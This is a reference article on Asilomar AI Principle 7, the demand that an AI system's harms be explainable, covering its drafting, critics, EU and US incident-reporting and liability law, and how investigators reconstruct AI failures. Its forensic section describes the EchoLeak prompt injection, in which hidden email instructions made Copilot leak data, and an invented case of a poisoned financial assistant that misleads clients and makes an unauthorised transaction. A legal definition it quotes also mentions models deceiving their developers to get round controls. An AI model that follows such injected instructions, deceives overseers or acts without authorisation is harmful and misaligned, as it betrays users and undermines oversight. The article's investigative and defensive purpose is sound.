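# Failure Transparency: Principle 7 of the Asilomar AI Principles

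## What Principle 7 says and how it was adopted

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. AI researchers, company executives, lawyers, economists and philosophers worked them out in January 2017 at a conference in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, convened the conference and published the principles. Principle 7, titled "Failure Transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why" (FLI, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017). *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is a separate document that sets out seven principles and followed another conference at the same site.

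### What the sentence leaves open

Principle 7 is thirteen words long and leaves most practical questions open. It does not specify who must be able to find the cause of a harm. A developer has the model, its training data and the staff who built it, and can learn things that a victim's lawyer cannot, so the same system may satisfy the principle for the developer but not for the lawyer. The principle also sets no deadline. An operator deciding whether to take a fleet of cars off the road needs an answer within days, while a court can wait for years. Finally, the principle sets no standard of proof. Civil courts in many countries ask whether a cause is more likely than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof.

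The largest gap in Principle 7 concerns whether a system's owner may keep running it when nobody can explain the harm it has done. On a strict reading, the principle is a condition of use and the owner may not; on a loose reading, it is a goal for research. The wording gives some support to the strict reading, because Principle 6, on safety, demands verification only "where applicable and feasible", and Principle 7 has no such qualification. The loose reading has some support from a post in which the organisers hoped that the whole list would provide "aspirational goals", quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The institute did little to settle the matter afterwards. The index of follow-up articles in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* includes thirteen pieces on particular principles, none with a title about failure transparency.

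The word "failure" in the title also fits badly with the sentence, which is about harm. A system can cause harm while working exactly as its designers intended, and engineers would not call that a failure.

### Why a neural network's weights give no reasons

In a conventional program, a programmer writes rules that an investigator can read, such as "brake if an obstacle is less than ten metres away". Most current AI systems instead rely on artificial neural networks. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by adjustable weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the products and another adjustable number b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. The result, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), becomes an input to the next layer. The final layer produces the answer, such as the probability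 that the image contains a pedestrian.

The weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network performs well, and the engineers have a file of numbers, many billions of them in the largest models. Each weight affects many outputs, so engineers cannot expect to find one that stands for "brake for pedestrians". Such a model is opaque, meaning that nobody can tell from its weights why it produced a given output. An investigator can look at every weight and replay every multiplication and still not know why the network mistook a person for a shadow.

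*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, by Scott Alexander, who attended the conference and wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, describes opacity as a recurring worry there. He imagined a prison inmate who asks why he did not get parole and is told that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle". He thought this would be hard to accept even if the system predicted reoffending better than any human. He also wondered whether people are any more transparent, since according to one view in psychology they only guess at their own motives.

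The phrase "even in principle" reflected the pessimistic end of opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, regretted that the meeting had not given more time to explainable machine learning, techniques that let a system give people an understandable account of what it has learned. He thought such explanation was possible, though to what degree was an open question. Researchers have since developed many methods for it. Weld also cautioned that any explanation rests on simplifying assumptions, which make it comprehensible, and that different audiences need different ones. This bears directly on Principle 7, because a simplification that satisfies a passenger may leave out the detail an accident investigator is looking for.

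### Four levels of "why"

The word "why" would be ambiguous even if the model were perfectly readable. Lawyers commonly start with the but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. They test for it by imagining the situation without that factor but otherwise unchanged, and asking whether the harm would still occur.

Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian at dusk, and the collision would not have happened if the car had read its camera image correctly. It also would not have happened if the pedestrian had not decided to walk home, or if the company had not decided to operate on that street, so the but-for test identifies too many causes. If the camera software and the brakes both failed, and either fault alone would have caused the collision, the test misses both causes, because the collision would still have happened if only one of them had failed.

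An investigator therefore has to decide what kind of factor to look for. It helps to distinguish four levels of "why," a division made for this reference and not taken from the Asilomar text.

| Level | Question | Possible answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | What happened, and in what order? | The pedestrian stepped out three seconds before impact, and the car braked only in the last half second. |
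| Part that failed | Which component did not do its job? | The camera and brakes worked; the image-recognition model labelled the pedestrian a shadow. |
| Computation inside the model | What in the network's calculation led to that label? | The network relied on the outline of the legs, which a long coat hid. |
| Training or management decision | Which human choice put a model with this weakness on the road? | The training images showed few people in long coats, and managers skipped a test at dusk to meet a launch date. |

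Opacity most directly affects the third level. Someone with good records can establish the sequence of events without examining the inside of the network, and company emails may reveal the skipped test. That could be enough for a family seeking compensation. But without the third answer, the engineer who has to repair the car can only guess whether more pictures taken at dusk will fix the fault. A system can therefore satisfy Principle 7 on one reading of "why" and fail it on another.

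### How the conference settled on the wording

The conference, Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and lists about 160 participants, including academics, staff of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and a few people from advocacy groups.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began work on the principles before the meeting by reviewing existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how society should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the draft and produced some new principles, better versions of old ones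 and, in several cases, rival wordings of the same principle. In a final survey, all attendees indicated how far they supported each version of each principle. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

That threshold is high, but participants could back the same sentence with quite different ideas of what it meant. In a sardonic account of the discussions on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that he thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and had heard that some participants rolled their eyes while other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Weld signed the list despite concerns about the wording of many principles, because he agreed with its spirit. FLI's account gives no separate level of support for Principle 7 and does not mention whether it had a rival version.

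The letter page now carries the misleading date of 11 August 2017, but the text was public in January. On 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported over 1,500 signatories.

### Earlier versions of the demand

The idea behind Principle 7 was in print before the Asilomar conference met. On 13 December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body for engineers, released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment. Its opening chapter, *General Principles*, contains three consecutive clauses that closely resemble Asilomar principles. The first concerns human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, the same four items as in Principle 11. The second and Principle 6 both contain the phrase "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime".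 The third is the forerunner of Principle 7: if a system causes harm, "it must always be possible to discover the root cause".

The Asilomar drafters probably took the wording from there, though the evidence is circumstantial. In its account of the drafting, FLI mentions a review of earlier reports but does not identify them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he saw the list as something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, and he mentioned those of Stanford, the IEEE and the White House. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked on the IEEE initiative, spoke on the conference's ethics panel. Together with the three matching clauses in a row, this makes coincidence hard to believe, but none of it shows who brought the wording over or when.

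If the drafters did borrow the clause, they weakened it. "Must always" became "should", and "root cause", which in engineering usually means the underlying fault whose removal would prevent a repeat, became "why". The IEEE chapter is also more specific about who needs to know. It calls for accident investigators to understand the internal process that led to an accident, and for judges, juries, lawyers and expert witnesses to have what they need at trial. For investigators, it suggests secure storage of sensor and internal data, modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

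The roboticist Alan Winfield made the same case in a January 2017 blog post, based on what he called the "radical proposition" that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. Winfield recounted on Robohub that he had co-chaired the committee behind the IEEE chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), so his post is not independent evidence that the idea was spreading. Nothing in the post connects it to the Asilomar draft. It is still valuable because Winfield answered the question about use that Principle 7 leaves open. He wrote that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like a flight recorder. By then he was also working on the project that became the IEEE 7001 transparency standard.

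### Principle 8 and the charge of narrowness

Principle 8, "Judicial Transparency", is the closest to Principle 7, but it is narrower and stricter. It covers any part that an autonomous system plays in judicial decisions, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It requires a "satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority", whereas Principle 7 requires only that it be possible to find an explanation. If the prediction about Alexander's inmate was accurate, the system has not failed and the state may deny that it has harmed him, so Principle 7 gives him little basis for demanding an explanation. Principle 8 would give him a claim to one, provided that a parole hearing counts as a judicial decision.

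Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety, refused to sign the list. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called Principles 7 and 8 helpful but "much too narrow". He argued that many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. An inquiry into harm begins only when somebody notices it, so a system that slowly shifts the opinions of millions may never trigger one. He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and the means of every advanced system. He responded to the worry that this would help malicious builders by arguing that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect large AI projects by their use of computing power, networks and electricity. He conceded that companies and states would lose competitive advantage, but argued that the stakes for humanity outweighed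 that.

The best reply to Hibbard's complaint that Principle 7 is too narrow to be useful draws on Winfield, who was not writing about Hibbard. Winfield says transparency "is not one thing", because users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public each need something different. General disclosure of what a system is for would not give an investigator the log of the last ten seconds before a crash, so a principle confined to harm is still useful. This reply does not answer the point about unnoticed harm, and Hibbard was right that Principle 7 needs a companion principle. Winfield's own list includes the public, and he even counted search engines among safety-critical systems because manipulated results could mislead very large numbers of people.

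In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticized the choice of who wrote the principles. They compared the process with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where molecular biologists drew up safety guidelines for their own research. They argued that both invitation-only meetings let the people who build a technology define the terms of public debate. They thought the AI process was worse because participants had financial interests in the product and because FLI used the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should have priority, while neglecting harms already happening.

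Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, and they say the AI critic Meredith Whittaker was absent, although Conn lists her as present. The programme also included speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. The charge of longtermism fits Principle 7 poorly, since the principle applies to any AI system that does harm today. But their central point still holds. The public had no part in setting the agenda, and many of those who approved the wording worked for companies that might one day have to account for a harm. The principle doesn't give victims, regulators or courts a right to learn why an AI system caused harm.

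### Endorsements

The letter page shows 5,720 signatures. California's legislature has considered the principles twice. Its first resolution, *ACR 215* (2018), expressed support for all 23 as guiding values for AI development and policy. The Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018, and the Senate passed it on 30 August, unanimously according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles create no enforceable rules. Other laws later created binding duties to keep records and report harm.

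The second attempt, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), was "virtually identical" to the first, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, where it died. The policy database AGORA, in its entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative history shows no Senate vote and lists the final status as failed.

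## Rules that require records, investigations and explanations after harm

Legislators have since passed binding laws with some of the same requirements as Principle 7, though the similarity does not prove that the principle influenced them. Some of these laws require companies to keep records, and others require them to investigate, report or explain. European product liability law also determines who pays when nobody can find the cause.

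The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties. Most of them apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

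Annex I includes cars, such as the driverless car from the earlier example, but in a part to which most of the Act does not apply. For products in that part, Articles 102 to 109 only require the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take the high-risk requirements into account, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The pedestrian's family would depend mainly on vehicle law for evidence.

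### Keeping records

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The aim is traceability, which means keeping records of data, model versions and operation so that an investigator can trace an output to its sources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events the provider and deployer need to monitor the system in use.

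For most systems, Article 12 leaves the exact contents of the log to the provider. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A lawyer for someone the police wrongly arrested could learn from the log which image matched and which officer approved the match. Logs under Article 12 show the sequence of events and often the part that failed, but not the computation inside the model, such as why it matched two faces.

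Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that deployers have the same minimum. Six months is enough for a crash, which people notice at once, but it is short for a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, because the pattern may take years to discover.

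The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs usually contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check the system. A log may show that a nurse accepted a recommendation but not that her manager had told her somebody else would review it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, likewise want organisations to preserve records of design changes, oversight structures and approvals along with technical data. The criticism is sound because the machine's log seldom contains evidence of management decisions.

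None of these logging duties applies as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the relevant part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, distinguishes the same five audiences as Winfield did, including incident investigators. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each audience, so a designer can specify how much an investigator will be able to learn and a buyer can check it. The standard has no deadline and binds only those who adopt it or accept it in a contract. Its recorders serve mainly the first two levels of "why", although its definition of transparency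 covers information about the causes of a system's behaviour. Because Winfield worked on both this standard and the earlier IEEE draft, the standard seems more likely to share origins with Principle 7 than to derive from it.

### Investigating a serious incident

Article 73 is the part of the Act closest to Principle 7. It applies to serious incidents, which are those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

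The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died. The limit is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

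After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. This requirement resembles the rule against moving wreckage at a crash site, but it is weaker because the provider only has to give notice, not get permission.

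The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "altering" broadly to include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. This matters because a provider whose product has just injured someone has good reason to patch it immediately. Saving a complete copy of the old version before patching would protect both the public and the evidence, but Article 73 does not explicitly require a copy.

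The draft guidance also adopts the but-for test, though a probable link is enough. The cause may be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then misdiagnoses the patient. The but-for test has the weakness described earlier. If the doctor would have misread the scan the same way without the software, the software was not a but-for cause, and its provider might conclude that it has nothing to report.

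The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), asks for the likely causality and, in the final report, for "possible root causes /causative factors". It doesn't specify the level at which to explain the cause. A provider could write that the model misclassified an image, which names the part that failed, or that the training set contained too few such images, which points to a decision. The form doesn't ask how the model's computation led from the shortage of images to the misclassification.

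The Act also makes the provider investigate, though the provider may have to pay if the investigation finds it at fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and general product safety law lets it order a recall if the risk is serious. But Article 73 does not make continued use of the system depend on finding the cause. A provider could comply by investigating honestly and failing to find the cause, so the Act does not adopt the strict reading of Principle 7.

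Whether Article 73 is in force is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market on the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on today. That argument looks strong, and unless a court or regulator rejects it, the duty to investigate will have little practical effect before December 2027.

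The Omnibus treats machinery separately. It requires the Commission to add to machinery law counterparts of several AI Act duties, including those in Articles 19 and 73. These are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind popular chatbots. It requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

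The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), Commitment 9 of the code requires a signatory to make its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The signatory must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. These outside sources are important because a company's own monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

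The report must describe the chain of events and the model's involvement, and include a root cause analysis. Under the code, that analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Those factors could include the computation inside the model, but a company could also name only the user's prompt and the filter that failed to catch it.

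### Reporting in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same definition.

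The definition is wider than Principle 7 because deception can count before anyone is harmed. But it is much narrower in the scale of harm it covers, since "catastrophic" in California's law refers to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. One pedestrian's death from an ordinary image-recognition error would not qualify.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
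|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required content | Date, reason the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Probably similar |
| Must the report state a cause? | No | No | Probably not |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2027, though some duties may start later |

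The four items for New York come from the statute, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026). The "short and plain statement" can describe the sequence of events without giving a cause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the state's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline gets a warning out quickly, but few developers will understand a complex failure within three days. The EU code deals with this by requiring a final report later. California allows a developer to amend its report but does not require it to.

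In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a law enforcement or public safety authority within 24 hours. California has a similar 24-hour rule. The Illinois act is modelled in significant part on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so it probably does not require developers to state the cause of an incident.

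The Illinois law requires a developer to give some thought to causes before it reports an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions an exclusion for harm that a model caused together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", so a developer has to judge its model's causal role to know whether the exclusion applies. According to the same firm, a group of duties on large developers starts on 1 January 2028, but the firm's summary does not make entirely clear whether incident reporting is one of them.

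Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, so an investigator may later find evidence in it of a poor management decision. The auditors review a company's practices but do not investigate particular harms. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each of the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None appears to create an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes.

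### Explaining a decision

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted non-binding AI principles with no deadlines in 2019. Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, developers and operators should give affected people understandable information about the factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". According to the commentary, explainability can reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets.

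Principle 1.5, on accountability, calls for traceable datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries about them. It is closer to Principle 7 than Principle 1.3 is, because it can help an investigator check what happened, including which part failed and which decisions led to the failure. Principle 1.3 is mainly for people affected by the result.

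Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a legal right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on an AI system's output. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the reply. Like Article 73, it is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since August 2026, but it is similarly unclear whether any system yet counts as high-risk.

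An explanation of this kind can be true and complete without revealing the cause of a harm. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its scoring system gave her a low score, mainly because of two missed payments. The bank meets its duty by telling her this. But another person with the same name missed those payments, and a data company had merged their files. The bank's explanation lets her challenge the decision, which BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) describes as the purpose of the right. Finding out how the files were merged still requires examining the data company's records, and Article 86 gives her no right to that inquiry.

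The duty to explain a decision and the need to investigate a failure can each arise without the other. The bank owes an explanation even if the score was correct and nothing failed. A patient burned by a faulty scanner needs an investigation, although nobody has made a decision about her that Article 86 would cover.

### Paying for harm that nobody can explain

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) helps injured people who cannot prove how a product failed. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being refused a loan.

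Suppose a woman with diabetes buys a newly marketed insulin pump in 2027. A neural network in the pump sets her dose. One night the pump gives her more insulin than she needs, and she has a seizure and breaks her arm. The dose was high but within the pump's normal range, so there is no obvious malfunction.

She ordinarily has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Her hospital records and the pump's display history make the claim plausible, so under Article 9 a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective.

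Suppose the manufacturer hands over everything, including the dose logs, the test results and the network's weights. The claimant's expert reruns the calculation and gets the same dose, but still cannot explain why the network produced it. The claimant might lose under the ordinary burden of proof.

Article 10 gives her another way to win. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if they are excessively difficult for her to prove, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that they are at least likely. The directive's preamble cites the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity. As evidence of likelihood, she can use the disclosed records, which show that eleven other users had similar night-time emergencies in the month after a software update and that hardly anyone had them before it.

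The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, for example by showing that she had told the pump about a large meal that she never ate. This will be harder if the manufacturer does not understand its own network. If the rebuttal fails, the manufacturer must compensate her even though nobody has discovered why the network chose that dose, so the third level of "why" remains unanswered. Still, the rule gives manufacturers a financial reason to build systems whose failures they can explain.

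Her case depends heavily on the records. The directive gives her three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is only six months. Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose only evidence it still has. If no other law required the manufacturer to keep the logs and it deleted them in the seventh month, there may be no logs left to disclose, and it is unclear whether their absence would count as a failure to disclose.

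## How investigators reconstruct an AI failure

A legal duty to investigate is useful only if investigators can trace a failure to its cause from the surviving evidence. As in ordinary computer forensics, they collect, preserve, analyse and report on that evidence. How much they can establish depends largely on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three kinds. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and training data, as its developer normally does. One with grey-box access has the deployed system's logs, prompts and settings but not the model itself, as is usual for a company that rents a model from someone else. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and has to ask for everything else. Many real cases are mixed, such as when an investigator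 has the weights but not the training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented case through all four steps. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can search a document store and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction that nobody authorised. Somebody may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, planted a false document in the store, or hidden instructions in a text that the assistant read (prompt injection). A model update or weak transaction checks could also be the cause. The firm investigates with grey-box access, the model's provider with white-box access, and a regulator with black-box access.

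### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Computer forensics investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish.

| Evidence, shortest-lived first | Obstacle for the investigator |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | The chips may overwrite it before a request is even finished |
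| Full text the model received, including retrieved documents | It usually vanishes with the request unless the operator logs it |
| Messages to and from tools, in transit | Only a recorder that is already running can capture them |
| Memory of the host computer | Few tools can interpret it |
| Logs of requests and responses | The operator may never have switched logging on |
| Document store | It changes as people add and remove documents |
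| Records of the system's actions, and its stored memory | They exist only if the software keeps them |
| Model weights | They are stable, but usually only the provider has them |
| Training data and its history | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the original developer |

The people who first notice the harm therefore have trouble getting evidence. They can get the evidence at the top of the table only if somebody set up recording beforehand. The evidence at the bottom is often the best guide to where a fault came from, but it belongs to a company that may be responsible for the fault. In the invented case, the firm collects its logs, prompts, customer histories, document store and records of the policy checks. The provider can add the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over.

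Good preparation narrows the gap. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what companies should keep for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. The list has three parts:

- activity logs, with every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including any written reasoning;
- system documentation, including the exact version, its settings and a log of changes;
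- information about the tools, such as what the agent tried to do with them, what came back and which errors occurred.

Complete logs contain private data, so they suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the rest on request.

They also report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to approved customers under which they stored nothing by default. A 30-day limit could erase the financial assistant's first bad conversations before the unauthorised transaction exposed the scheme. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as in financial decisions.

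### Preserving evidence, and the problem of replay

Weights and datasets are easy to preserve. The investigator copies the file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a court can check that the copy is genuine. In the invented case, the provider copies and hashes its model, and the firm freezes the document store and exports its logs with hashes and timestamps. The regulator can save only transcripts and the version name that the provider reports, and then learns that the provider has updated the model. It cannot prove that the model now available is the one that misled the clients. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. The AI Act does not define such a mechanism.

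Even with the right model, an investigator who enters the original prompt may get a different answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the same prompt should therefore always give the same text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

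The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums. A busy server can therefore produce slightly different numbers from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

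Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 in the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how an open-source server program added a similar mode. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that outputs also vary with the number and version of the chips, so an investigator still needs matching equipment. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, where an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

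A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a system did not do what a victim alleges. Suppose a harmful answer comes up in 8 of every 1,000 runs, as "New York City" did. An investigator who tries the prompt once will almost certainly miss it, and would need about 373 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Investigators should run the prompt many times and report how often the harmful answer appears.

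### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind. Saying that an agent "misunderstood" an email identifies which step failed, but doesn't explain the computation inside the model. In their framework, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm.

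They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Investigators can identify the malicious email and the missing filter from public information, but they can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's request, or distinguished the two and followed the attacker's instructions anyway. These failures need different fixes. To tell them apart, investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may not match the process that produced the output.

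In the financial case, the provider traces the bad advice to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate as high-confidence. They rate as medium-confidence the firm's findings that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. The regulator builds a model that imitates the original and shows that the harmful pattern is systematic, but cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the original model or from its inputs.

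The "high" rating needs some caution because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn, methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and do not prove causation by themselves. The provider may also have reasons to prefer one answer, especially if somebody else supplied the poisoned data. The firm's finding also raises a question about management. If the checks ran as configured and the unauthorised transaction still went through, who chose that configuration?

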